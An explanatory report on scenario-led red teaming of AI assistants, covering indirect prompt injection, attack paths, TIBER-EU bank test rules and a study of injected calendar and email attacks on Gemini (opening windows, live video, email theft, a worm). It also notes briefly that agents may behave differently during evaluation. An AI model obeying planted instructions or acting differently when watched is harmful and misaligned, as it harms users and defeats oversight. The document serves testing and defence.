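# Scenario-Led Red Teaming of AI Systems in Organisations

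## What a scenario-led test is and what it tests

A scenario-led test is an authorised exercise in which testers play a likely attacker, choose something that attacker would want, and pursue it across a whole system instead of checking the components one by one. The method grew out of military war games and computer security. Organisations now apply it to artificial intelligence because language models, as well as answering questions, now read company mail, search files and take actions in software. The testers want to know whether small weaknesses can combine to cause serious harm, and whether the organisation's defenders would prevent, notice or stop it.

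### An ordinary assistant and its six parts

An accounts clerk might ask the AI assistant their employer provides to office staff to summarise the morning's email, find the current contract with a supplier, and open a ticket with the finance desk if the supplier's details have changed. The assistant does all this under the clerk's own login. Even this ordinary office software has six parts that an attacker could use.

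Identity determines what the other parts can access. The assistant can open whatever the clerk can open, and it may also hold its own accounts, tokens or keys for logging in to other systems, which security staff call non-human identities. Retrieval fetches documents, emails or records and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The prompt is the whole input, which combines the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the retrieved text. The language model counts as an agent because it can take actions through tools as well as produce text. The tools here are mail search, document search and the ticketing system. The business workflow is whatever people and other software then do with the result. In this case, a colleague at the finance desk reads the ticket and edits the supplier's record.

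*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, divides an agent system in much the same way, into a model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The list of six doesn't include memory separately because stored notes enter the model's input, as retrieved documents do.

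Trust boundaries are the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. A stranger's email crosses one when it arrives in the clerk's mailbox, another when retrieval copies it into the prompt, and a third if something in it ends up in a ticket. A spam filter probably checks the first crossing, but it is much less clear who or what checks the other two.

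### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant, only a way to put text where the assistant will find it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

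Programmers solved a similar-looking problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is command and which part is data, so that the database never runs the data. David C argues that language models have nowhere to apply such a fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and "instruction" and "data" are the developer's categories, not the model's. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) similarly explains that text from trusted and untrusted sources arrives as one sequence of tokens and passes through the same layers of the model.

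Developers do label the text, with markers for the user's words, the model's own words and the output of tools. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much those labels affect how models interpret text. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the probe could not learn to rely on style or content. They then applied it to text whose label and style disagreed. In one model, text that read like a user's request but was labelled as tool output registered as 88% user and 9% tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time where it measured the most.

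Models can still look very safe. In the same experiments, standard injections fooled most of the models, all OpenAI systems from 2025, in at most 2% of attempts, but an unfamiliar kind of attack fooled every one of them in 56% to 70% of attempts. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had memorised known attacks without learning to tell whose words they were reading. If so, a good score on a benchmark of known attacks may not show that a model is safe. Newer models may do better, though probably not well enough. *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026), which draws on conversations with five experts at a French security conference in October 2026, reports that even the best models could not yet fend off injection attacks.

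*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that even a better model cannot fully close the gap if it represents instructions and data in one shared space with nothing enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not apply to designs that enforce a separation, and an imperfect defence can still be worth having.

David C advises assuming that the model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and using ordinary software to limit what it can do. (A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged party gets to act on its behalf.) He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. The clerk's assistant breaks this rule every morning because it reads strangers' email with the clerk's full access.

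### How a minor weakness becomes a serious one

Suppose a tester examines the clerk's assistant part by part and records three observations. Search results include text from outside senders. The ticketing system does not distinguish tickets the clerk wrote from tickets the assistant wrote. The finance desk does not telephone a supplier about a change that a colleague has requested. Each observation would probably get a low rating on its own, and the last might not appear in a technical report.

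Each part treats what it receives as already checked. The ticketing system relies on the login, and the finance desk relies on the ticketing system. A stranger's text can therefore reach the finance desk as a colleague's request, even though nobody has stolen a password or broken any software. Testers call this an attack path, a series of steps from first entry to the attacker's goal, each using one weakness.

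The six agencies work through a larger version. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, because the actions appear normal in the audit log and come from a trusted identity. In another of their examples, the weak point is a stale permission. A customer-support agent relies on access decisions made at start-up, so a compromised scheduling component can use it to reach account functions. Poor separation between agents then exposes billing and refunds.

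Both examples are invented. They show how a failure could unfold but not how often failures happen, so the disclosed cases in later sections are stronger evidence. The mechanism is a general one, which Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call a cross-layer cascade in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A failure starts at one layer and spreads through the system's own connections, as when a poisoned document causes the system to take an action.

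The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that developers correct even a flaw that merely exposes a system's inner workings. Such a flaw may do no harm by itself, but an attacker can use it as a step towards a further attack. Following this advice literally would take a lot of work, since any large system has many flaws that look harmless. A scenario-led test is one way to set priorities, because it finds which of these flaws lie on a path to something the organisation cares about.

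### Three kinds of test

"Red teaming" and "penetration testing" are loose terms in AI, and they cover at least three activities.

| | Probing a model | Component-by-component penetration test | Scenario-led test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can someone make this model give a bad answer? | Where can the parts of this system fail? | What could a particular attacker achieve, and would the defenders notice? |
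| Output | Examples of bad answers, often with an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal) | Weaknesses listed by component, with repairs | An account of the attack path, with what the defenders saw and missed |
| Better choice when | The organisation is choosing, training or updating a model | The system is new or about to go live | The system is in use, touches money or sensitive data, and has defenders to test |

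Much of what AI developers call red teaming belongs in the first column. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the field focuses on the flaws of individual models and neglects the systems, users and surroundings in which they work. They would keep model probing and add system-level work around it, starting before anything is built. In the clerk's case, probing might establish that the model ignores planted instructions 98 times in 100. What happens the other two times depends on the login, the tools and the finance desk, so further probing of the model won't reveal it.

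The clearest comparison of the other two columns comes from LevelBlue, a company that sells both services. *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* calls them architecture-led and threat-led. In an architecture-led test, engineers walk the testers through the design, and the testers then check each connector, data store and interface against published lists of threats. Engineers can act on the findings directly because each one concerns a specific component. In a threat-led test, the testers start with a profile of an attacker and a goal, then chain their steps together. This requires more from the client, who has to agree objectives and tighter rules and involve security staff, application owners and sometimes executives.

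LevelBlue advises many organisations to buy the architecture-led test first and the threat-led test later. It has a commercial interest in this advice, but bodies with nothing to sell support most of the reasoning. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets rules for realistic test attacks on banks and other financial firms, describes penetration tests as detailed and useful but often confined to a single system, so that they miss the full course of a targeted attack. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, mentions evaluators who examine a network before a red team arrives, so that the red team meets it in its most secure state. The order makes sense because a client that starts with the threat-led test may pay a great deal for testers to get in through an unpatched server and learn little else.

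Scenario-led testing has limited coverage because the testers follow only one path, or a few, and learn little about the components they never touch. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the system is sound. Where nobody monitors the assistant, half the exercise has nothing to measure, so the organisation would do better to spend the money on monitoring.

A test's label is a poor guide to what kind of test it is, so buyers do better to ask which question the testers will answer. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) defines a penetration test as a controlled attack on selected components, but in one of its examples researchers ask a language model for help with various crimes, which is model probing. European financial regulation uses "threat-led penetration test" for what this account calls a scenario-led test.

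### The course of an exercise

The red team is the people, or AI agents, who play the attacker. The blue team is the defenders whose detection and response are being tested. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. In many exercises nobody tells the blue team about the test, because defenders who expect an attack behave differently. The control team is the few people in the tested organisation who know about the test and manage its risks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for control teams requires them to arrange a way to hear what the blue team is doing, because control team members usually do not belong to it.

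The Japan AI Safety Institute sets out an exercise in fifteen steps, from the decision to launch one to the follow-up after repairs. Eight are enough to show the logic:

1. Threat model. The organisation writes down who might attack, what they want, what access they start with and what they could reach. For the clerk's assistant, one entry might be a fraudster who can send email to the company and wants a payment.
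2. Attack catalogue. The testers consult a public list of attacker goals and techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS, so that the exercise does not depend on what they happen to think of.
3. Scenario. They pick an attacker and a goal and agree on a flag, a target that shows the red team has reached the goal. A change to a dummy supplier's record would do, and would cost nobody any money.
4. Rules of engagement. A written agreement fixes what testers may touch, which techniques are forbidden and who can stop the test. For AI systems LevelBlue adds limits on the number of queries, boundaries on what the agent may do, and procedures for undoing it.
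5. Controlled execution. The red team goes after the flag and keeps a record of every step.
6. Assessment. The organisation works out what its defences prevented, what its staff detected and how they responded. The red and blue teams may replay the attack together to find what everyone missed, which is called purple teaming.
7. Repair. The owners of each failed control fix it, including controls that consist of people and procedures.
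8. Retest. The testers try again.

Testers must decide where to run the test. The six agencies recommend trying agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy, before deployment. The ECB wants its tests run on live production systems, despite the risk of crashes and data loss. Both approaches are reasonable because they serve different purposes. A sandbox leaves out the finance desk and the unsuspecting blue team, whose responses a live test can examine. Sandbox results may also mislead because, as the agencies note, agents can behave differently during an evaluation. Wherever the test takes place, the testers need to record the whole run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends evaluating the sequence of actions because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to harm.

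A scenario-led test assesses prevention, detection and response, which take a slightly different form when the attacker works through an assistant. Prevention means the attacker's planted instruction never leads to a harmful action, either because the model does not follow it or because a control outside the model blocks the action. Detection means a defender notices the assistant doing something its user did not ask for, even though the login is genuine. Response means defenders cut off the assistant's access, undo what it did, and find out who or what has already relied on its output.

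An organisation can easily credit a defence with more than it did. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A detector may raise an alarm at suspicious wording without showing whether the model obeyed it. The clerk's employer could have a filter that flags hundreds of odd emails, yet its security desk might not know which of them, if any, produced a ticket. Records of tool use are more informative. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls could give defenders an early warning. Collecting those records can be difficult, because agents produce long, repetitive logs and, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out, some tools operate outside the area that the organisation monitors.

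The ECB's tests do not end in a pass or a fail, and retests are best treated the same way. If the repair is a filter for the red team's wording, resending that wording will show only that the filter works, and David C warns that attackers can rephrase without limit. Testers should vary the wording and check the control that was supposed to work regardless of wording, such as a limit on what the assistant may change without a person's approval. They should also repeat the attempt, because an agent can act differently on identical prompts and one clean run after a repair may be luck.

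## How supervised tests of European banks are planned and controlled

European bank supervisors have published the most complete set of rules for scenario-led testing on live systems. Their common handbook is TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), which the ECB last revised in January 2025. The ECB wrote it for testing whole organisations, including their staff, procedures and computers, and it does not mention AI. Anyone planning a test of a live AI assistant can still learn a lot from it, because many of the same problems would come up, such as what to do when the testers get stuck or when a defender who does not know about the test decides to call the police.

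### The legal duty and the people involved

Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms, including large banks, to undergo one of these tests at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the "significant" banks that the ECB supervises directly, states that DORA and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) are binding, while TIBER-EU is guidance on how to comply with them. The Commission drafted its regulation to mirror TIBER-EU, so the two agree on most points.

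Banks whose failure could damage the wider financial system, known as systemically important banks, must take the tests, and so must the largest payment firms, insurers and trading venues. A payment firm is included, for instance, if it handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. Authorities can excuse a firm whose risks do not justify a test, and the ECB can change how often a bank takes one.

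Besides the red, blue and control teams, a supervised test involves a threat intelligence provider and a test manager. The provider, always an outside company, researches who might attack the bank and how. The test manager works for the supervising authority, approves the main documents, and can withhold official recognition if the bank does not conduct the test fairly.

Significant banks must also hire outside testers. The ECB prefers outsiders partly because a bank's own staff already know what its defences can detect. The Commission also sets minimum levels of experience, since a clumsy tester could bring down a live system. A red team needs a manager with at least five years in this kind of work and at least two more testers with two years each.

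### Critical functions and flags

A test begins with a letter from the authority. The bank then has three months to name a control team lead and submit a project plan, and six months from the letter to produce a scope document, which its board approves. The participants refer to the test by a code name to protect the bank's identity.

The scope document lists the bank's critical or important functions, such as making payments. A function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the terms of its licence. The ECB suggests listing at most ten functions. The bank lists the computer systems that support each function, and the control team sets at least one flag for each system in scope. Reaching a flag typically means compromising the system's confidentiality (an outsider can read its data), its integrity (an outsider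 can alter the data) or its availability (an outsider can make it stop working).

These choices set the testers' targets but put few limits on where they start. The ECB lets them use the bank's whole IT infrastructure to get in or to move towards a target. A minor office tool such as the accounts clerk's assistant can therefore be part of a test even if the bank would never call it critical.

### From intelligence to three scenarios

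The threat intelligence provider then spends about four to six weeks researching the bank and its attackers. It examines what outsiders can see of the bank, including leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and details that employees have posted online. It also studies the attackers, including what they want and how they usually work.

A real attacker could spend months gathering information about a bank and break the law to get it, while the provider has a few weeks and must stay within the law. To partly offset this, the ECB encourages the bank to supply a description of each system in scope and examples of recent attacks. In the ECB's experience, banks gain more from a test when they give the provider and testers more relevant information. But the provider should receive only what an advanced attacker could have found out with more time and fewer ethical constraints.

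The provider proposes a long list of scenarios. The control team lead chooses at least three, after hearing from the test manager and the testers, who judge whether each one is feasible. At least one must threaten the availability of a service, at least one the integrity of data, and at least one the confidentiality of information. Without this rule, a bank might choose three versions of data theft and not test whether an intruder could change its records unnoticed.

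The availability scenario is awkward to carry out because the European Commission forbids testers from intentionally interrupting a critical function. The testers presumably have to prove that they could stop a service without stopping it, perhaps by reaching the administrator's account that controls it. The wording of the flag therefore matters a great deal, and it's much better to settle it before the testers enter the system.

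Scenarios based on known attackers tend to miss new methods. To address this, TIBER-EU allows an optional "scenario-X", which may be based on an imagined future threat instead of evidence about a real attacker. At most one of the selected scenarios can be a scenario-X. If the bank has not planned one, the control team, testers and test manager can agree to convert an ordinary scenario into one during active testing.

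An attack through a bank's AI assistant would suit scenario-X, but a provider could probably also justify it as an ordinary scenario, because by late 2026 companies and researchers had disclosed enough weaknesses in workplace assistants to support this. The bank could then save scenario-X for a less familiar attack.

### The red team test plan

The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which usually takes two or three weeks. The plan contains most of the rules of engagement, and the testers' contracts contain the rest. The European Commission requires the plan to describe the attacker, their motives, the target systems and the flags for each scenario. It must also include the expected attack paths, the schedule, the communication channels and the risk management measures. Both the control team and the authority approve the plan before testing starts.

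The plan lists the techniques that testers may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. Testers may even enter a building to plant a device, if the bank formally consents and the law allows it. They may not destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to data, touch systems outside the agreed scope or disclose the results. The ECB also wants contracts to rule out blackmail, threats and bribery. Criminals use these methods, so a bank that resists the red team may still be vulnerable to a blackmailed employee.

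Only the control team, the bank's board, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority know about the test. They do not tell the blue team, which includes relevant staff at the bank's suppliers.

**Escalation contacts.** Because the test is secret, a defender who spots the testers has good reason to think the attack is real, and may shut down a system, call the police or warn other banks. The Commission therefore requires the control team to treat the blue team's reactions as a risk of the test. The ECB wants members of the control team at the top of the bank's incident-reporting chain, so that they can contain a false alarm before it spreads outside the bank. The test plan records the channels and procedures for reaching them.

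If the test is detected, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the test manager decides whether to accept it. If nothing else works, the testers and defenders can continue with a limited purple teaming exercise, which still counts towards the minimum testing time.

**Approval of changes.** Testers may improvise, and the ECB expects them to look for another route when one is blocked. However, any change to the approved plan, including its timeline, scope, target systems or flags, needs approval from both the control team lead and the test manager.

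The published texts differ on who can stop a test. Under the Commission's regulation, the control team lead may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of damage to data or services. TIBER-EU lets the control team order a temporary or complete halt at any time. Under the ECB's guide for significant banks, the control team pauses a test "in agreement with" the test manager. This difference could matter if a test needs to stop at night while the test manager is asleep. A sensible plan would name someone who can stop the test at once and inform the others afterwards.

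### Twelve weeks of testing, with some help

Active testing lasts at least twelve weeks. For each scenario, the testers must get into the bank's systems, move through them towards the flag, and get out. They can run the scenarios one after another or at the same time. They log every action and report at least weekly to the control team and the test manager.

Twelve weeks is a long time for a commercial security test, but a patient attacker would take longer. Testers may spend most of it failing to get past the first login, and the bank would then learn that its outer defences are strong but very little about the security of its internal systems. Leg-ups are meant to deal with this. The control team gives the testers information, or access such as an ordinary account on the internal network, and the test continues from there.

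The control team plans likely leg-ups in advance and sets deadlines for them. If the testers have not reached a milestone by its deadline, they can receive the planned help. Unplanned leg-ups need approval from both the control team and the test manager. The ECB advises against giving testers direct access to a flag or switching off security controls, either of which would remove what the bank wanted to test.

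A leg-up changes what the result means. Suppose testers receive an employee's login in week five and reach the payments system in week seven. The bank has learned that an intruder with that login could reach payments, and that these testers did not obtain a login themselves in the time available, either because the defences held or because time ran short. A summary that recorded only "flag captured" would hide the difference, so the red team's report and the final summary must list every leg-up.

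### Closure and its deadlines

When active testing ends, the control team lead tells the blue team about the test. The testers write a report on which paths worked, which failed and why. The blue team then records what it detected at each step of the attack, with supporting log entries. Next, the testers and the blue team replay the attack together. The testers must also remove any hidden access they installed and securely delete the passwords they collected. The ECB prefers them to do this after the replay, which may need the same systems in the same state.

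The closure deadlines in the table below come from Articles 12 and 13 of the European Commission's regulation, as published in the EU's Official Journal. The times for threat intelligence and planning are the ECB's estimates.

| Stage | Time allowed | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Scope document within 6 months of the authority's letter | Bank |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | Threat intelligence provider |
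| Red team test plan | About 2 to 3 weeks | Testers |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | Testers |
| Red team report | Within 4 weeks of the end of active testing | Testers |
| Blue team report, replay and purple teaming | Within 10 weeks of the end of active testing | Blue team, testers and control team |
| Summary report and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both team reports contain what they should | Bank |

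A bank that uses all the time allowed for preparation and closure, and the minimum for active testing, will need 14 or 15 months, plus the authority's time to assess the reports. That is reasonable for payment systems that change slowly, but it suits AI assistants less well because the bank or its supplier may replace the underlying model several times in that period.

The remediation plan must give the root cause of each finding, a repair with an expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of leaving the problem alone. It must also cover any risks the repair creates.

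### Why banks neither pass nor fail

The ECB presents a test as a way for a bank to learn its strengths and weaknesses, so there is no pass mark. At the end, the authority issues an attestation certifying that the bank conducted the test according to the rules. It can refuse to issue one if the bank warned its defenders about the test. A bank can receive an attestation even if its defences failed completely, because the document records the dates, the functions in scope and the length of active testing, but not whether the testers captured any flags.

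A score would also be hard to interpret, because two banks may face different attackers and testers and receive different amounts of help. The ECB describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". The tests probably also have no pass mark because one would give banks a reason to keep the scope narrow, refuse leg-ups and quietly warn the blue team.

Some of that pressure remains. The ECB's guide describes the test both as a learning experience for the bank and as "an effective supervisory tool", and the officials who supervise the bank assess the results and the repair plan. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank while its test is running. That may help the bank speak openly during the test, but it still knows that its supervisor will read about what went wrong.

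### What the ECB asked of banks in 2026

In 2026 the ECB began to focus on attackers who use AI. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* attributes this change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Only about 40 to 50 organisations had access to it at the time, none of them eurozone banks. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction."

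On 7 July, Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of significant banks and formally asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). The immediate priorities were to repair software flaws faster, improve monitoring and check that suppliers could keep up. In the longer term, banks were to replace outdated technology and practise recovering from attacks.

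Buch suggested exercises that simulate very fast attacks, the simultaneous use of previously unknown flaws, and the loss of a cloud service. The letter did not call for extra threat-led tests, but it postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the new work.

In Buch's view, AI greatly increases the speed and scale of existing risks but does not create entirely new ones. If that is right, the established method needs faster and more capable opponents more than it needs a redesign. The banks' action plans may provide the first evidence of how well prepared they are. Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats* reports that on 7 December Buch said the ECB was still reviewing the plans and would share its findings with the industry.

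The EU's three financial regulators, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), published their own advice on 31 July. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) warns that annual penetration tests may be too infrequent, because attackers with AI can exploit a flaw soon after it appears. It encourages firms to scan their systems continuously and to simulate AI-assisted attacks in their resilience tests. A full threat-led test every three years is not frequent enough for this, so banks would probably also need smaller, more frequent tests. The ESAs mention "scalable" threat-led testing but do not describe it in detail.

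### Whether a bank's own AI is in scope

These warnings are mostly about attackers using AI, and much less about whether a bank has to test the AI systems it runs.

Neither TIBER-EU nor the Commission's regulation mentions AI. Buch asks banks to update their limits on acceptable risk, partly to reflect "the internal use of such models". The ESAs go slightly further and include AI components among the assets that a firm should list in its inventory, but only as an example of good practice, and their annex creates no new requirements. So none of these four texts expressly requires a red team to test a bank's own AI.

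The general rules can still bring an AI system into a test, because scope depends on what a system does for the bank, whatever technology it uses. An agent that blocks stolen cards or handles payment disputes may well support a critical function, in which case the bank should list it. An agent that supports no critical function can also provide a way into the bank's systems. The bank proposes the scope and the authority approves it, so a test manager who asks about AI could have considerable influence over what is tested.

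Suppliers complicate this because many banks will be using a model that runs on another company's computers, and testers may not touch systems outside the agreed scope. The ECB recommends contracts that allow testing on a supplier's infrastructure. Without such a clause, a bank may have to leave the model provider out and test only its own side of the connection. Banks that share a supplier can also take part in a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must cover the supplier's systems. This could suit an AI company that serves many banks.

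### An illustration: rules for a customer-service agent

In an invented example, a high-street bank has an agent that answers customers' messages, looks up their records, refunds fees and orders replacement cards. The simulated attacker is a fraudster who holds an ordinary account and wants money and other customers' details. The two flags are an unjustified €20 refund to a test account and a marked entry in a fictitious customer's record.

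An ordinary test plan would already cover the attacker, the flags, the contacts and the forbidden techniques. The bank might add these entries for the agent.

| Entry | What the bank and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| Test accounts | The testers use ten accounts that the bank has opened for made-up customers. They may not pose as a real customer. |
| Spending limits | The agent can refund at most €50 at a time and €500 in total during the test. A daily limit on messages protects the service for real customers and keeps down the cost of running the model. |
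| Reversible actions | Refunds and changes of address are allowed on test accounts, because staff can undo them the same day. Payments to other banks, account closures and messages to real customers are forbidden. |
| Stop conditions | Testing stops if the agent changes a real customer's account, contacts a real customer or reaches the total spending limit, or if anyone finds signs of a real attacker. Either of two named people can disconnect the agent from its tools without asking permission. |
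| Retrieved personal data | If the agent reveals a real person's data, the tester stops, notes the time and the type of data, and tells the control team within an hour. Nobody copies the data into a report. The control team arranges its secure deletion and decides, with legal advice, whether the bank must report a breach. |

These entries have to account for the testers' limited control over the agent, which is less of a problem in a conventional test. The testers can promise not to send money outside the bank themselves, but they cannot promise that the agent will not. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to enforce the spending limits and block the forbidden actions.

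That extra software can distort the test. If it blocked every refund, the bank wouldn't find out whether its usual controls work. Setting the limit at €50 when the flag needs only €20 leaves room for the attack to succeed while keeping the possible loss small. The ban on outside payments is a harder problem, because it may hide a weakness that a real fraudster would use. The final report should list these restrictions so that nobody mistakes an action they blocked for proof that the bank's own defences work.

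A test may continue after the testers stop, because the agent may later read text they placed in customer messages or case notes. The testers should keep a list of everything they add, and the bank should remove those additions when the test ends or stops early. This resembles the Commission's requirement to remove hidden access, but it applies to text in customer files rather than programs on a server.

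If the agent resists the testers for four weeks, the control team could give them a leg-up, such as telling them which tools the agent has or giving them the login of a junior member of the service staff. The team should not remove the requirement that a manager approve large refunds, or show the testers the marked entry. If the testers then reach a flag with the staff login, the report should also record that the agent had resisted four weeks of attempts from outside.

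Finally, the plan should identify the version of the agent under test. A supplier might update the model in week six, and some earlier findings might no longer hold. The bank could ask the supplier to delay the update. If that isn't possible, the control team lead and the test manager could treat the update as a change to the target system and decide which attempts the testers should repeat.

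## From threat model to scenarios: the study of Google's Gemini assistant

TIBER-EU requires at least three scenarios for each test, but it gives banks no method for ranking the attacks possible through an AI assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) addressed this problem for Gemini, the assistant that Google connects to its email, calendar, documents and smart-home controls. They described an attacker, listed 14 things the attacker could achieve, and ranked them by risk. They attacked only their own accounts, and no blue team was defending them, so the study is a good model for planning a test but provides no evidence about detection.

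Nassi and colleagues borrowed the method from the car industry. ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for vehicle cybersecurity, includes a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers identify what needs protecting and who might attack it, then score how much harm each attack would do and how easily someone could carry it out. After choosing defences, they score the attacks again. The researchers rewrote the scoring scales for a person who uses an AI assistant.

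### An attacker with an email address

The attacker in the study knows the victim's email address and has no special skill in attacking machine learning. The attacker could be a burglar who wants a window open, a spouse or boss who wants to know where the victim is, a marketer, a nosy colleague or an obsessive fan. None of them can log in to the victim's account. They can only send an email or calendar invitation, or share a document, with hidden instructions for the assistant.

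The victim is a private individual who uses Gemini to check emails and meetings and to control home appliances. The attack starts when the victim asks an everyday question, such as what meetings are coming up, and the assistant fetches the attacker's text along with the requested information.

Gemini already had some protection against this. One model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents for email, the calendar or the home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and no agent can see another's working context, so a compromised calendar agent can't directly make the home agent open a window. But the orchestrator has to read the calendar agent's report, which could include the attacker's text. The isolation failed at this trust boundary because nothing reliably separated a description of a meeting from an instruction. In many of the demonstrations, the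 harmful action came later in the conversation, after a harmless remark from the user, so a check on the original request alone would have missed it.

One objection is that many people would never see a stranger's invitation. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues reply that most people probably keep the default setting, and that a spouse or colleague would count as a known sender anyway. They add that the stricter setting could put people off, because Google warns that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. These replies are plausible, but the researchers collected no data on how many people use each setting. Some of their attacks arrived by email, which the calendar setting does not affect.

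### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The researchers grouped the scenarios by how far the planted instructions reached.

| Class of threat | What the planted instructions affect | Scenarios and their risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Phishing (very high), abusive language (high), spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Notes that the assistant keeps between conversations | Disinformation (low) |
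| Tool misuse | Other tools of the agent that fetched the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | Opening the windows (critical), switching on the boiler (high), switching the lights on or off (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Live video of the user (critical), stolen emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical), stolen meeting details (very high), the user's location (high), an unwanted download (medium) |

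All four critical scenarios are in the last two classes, where the assistant acts outside the service that supplied the planted text. The same invitation could cause a nuisance or a break-in, depending on what the owner had connected to the assistant. A list of the assistant's permissions is therefore probably a better starting point for planning a test than a collection of clever prompts.

Nassi and colleagues describe all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but they claim less for three of them. For disinformation, they rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They present phishing as an extension of their spam attack, and the worm, which would email itself to the victim's contacts, as an extension of the email theft. So two of the six scenarios rated critical or very high are inferred from other attacks. The inferences seem reasonable, but a test plan should distinguish them from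 demonstrated attacks.

### How the scores work

A scenario's likelihood is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the attack is easy in that respect. The table shows the marks for a typical scenario before and after the defences that the researchers propose.

| Factor | What earns a 3 | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone is enough | 3 | 1 |
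| Expertise | A beginner could do it | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | The attack works at any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The attacker needs no private information | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | The victim does not have to do anything | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and 13 of the 14 scenarios score 2.5. The other, phishing, scores 2.17, which is only "likely", because the victim also has to hand over their details.

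To rate impact, the researchers score the financial, operational, safety and privacy harm from negligible to critical and keep the worst of the four scores. A loss of more than $10,000 is critical, and so is the theft of someone's emails. A deleted meeting is minor because the user can easily restore it. A grid then combines impact with likelihood to give the risk rating. For example, a very likely attack with moderate impact is a high risk.

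The researchers' headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the ratings they list give 10 of 14, or 71%. The 73% may come from counting the live-video attack twice, since they ran it through both calendar and email, which would make 11 of 15. They also rate the impact of disinformation as minor in one place and negligible in another. If it is minor, their grid makes disinformation a medium risk instead of a low one. Neither inconsistency changes the main finding.

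It matters more whether small changes in the marks would alter the ratings. Without the defences, they mostly would not. For example, an attack through a shared document should lose a point on the researchers' own scale, because people ask their assistant about documents less often. That lowers the average to 2.33 and makes the attack "likely", but the same ten scenarios still rate high or above.

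The ratings with the defences would change more easily. The average of 1.17 is just below 1.2, the upper limit for "unlikely". Preparation is marked 0 on the assumption that an attacker would need months to get past the defences. If a capable AI model cut that to three weeks, the mark would be 1 and the average 1.33, and the ratings for the live video, the open windows and the stolen emails would all go from medium back to high.

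Another weakness of averaging is that easy factors can offset an obstacle that would stop almost everyone. An attack that needed equipment on the level of Pegasus, the commercial spyware, would score 0 for equipment. If it were easy in every other respect, it would still average 2.5 and count as very likely.

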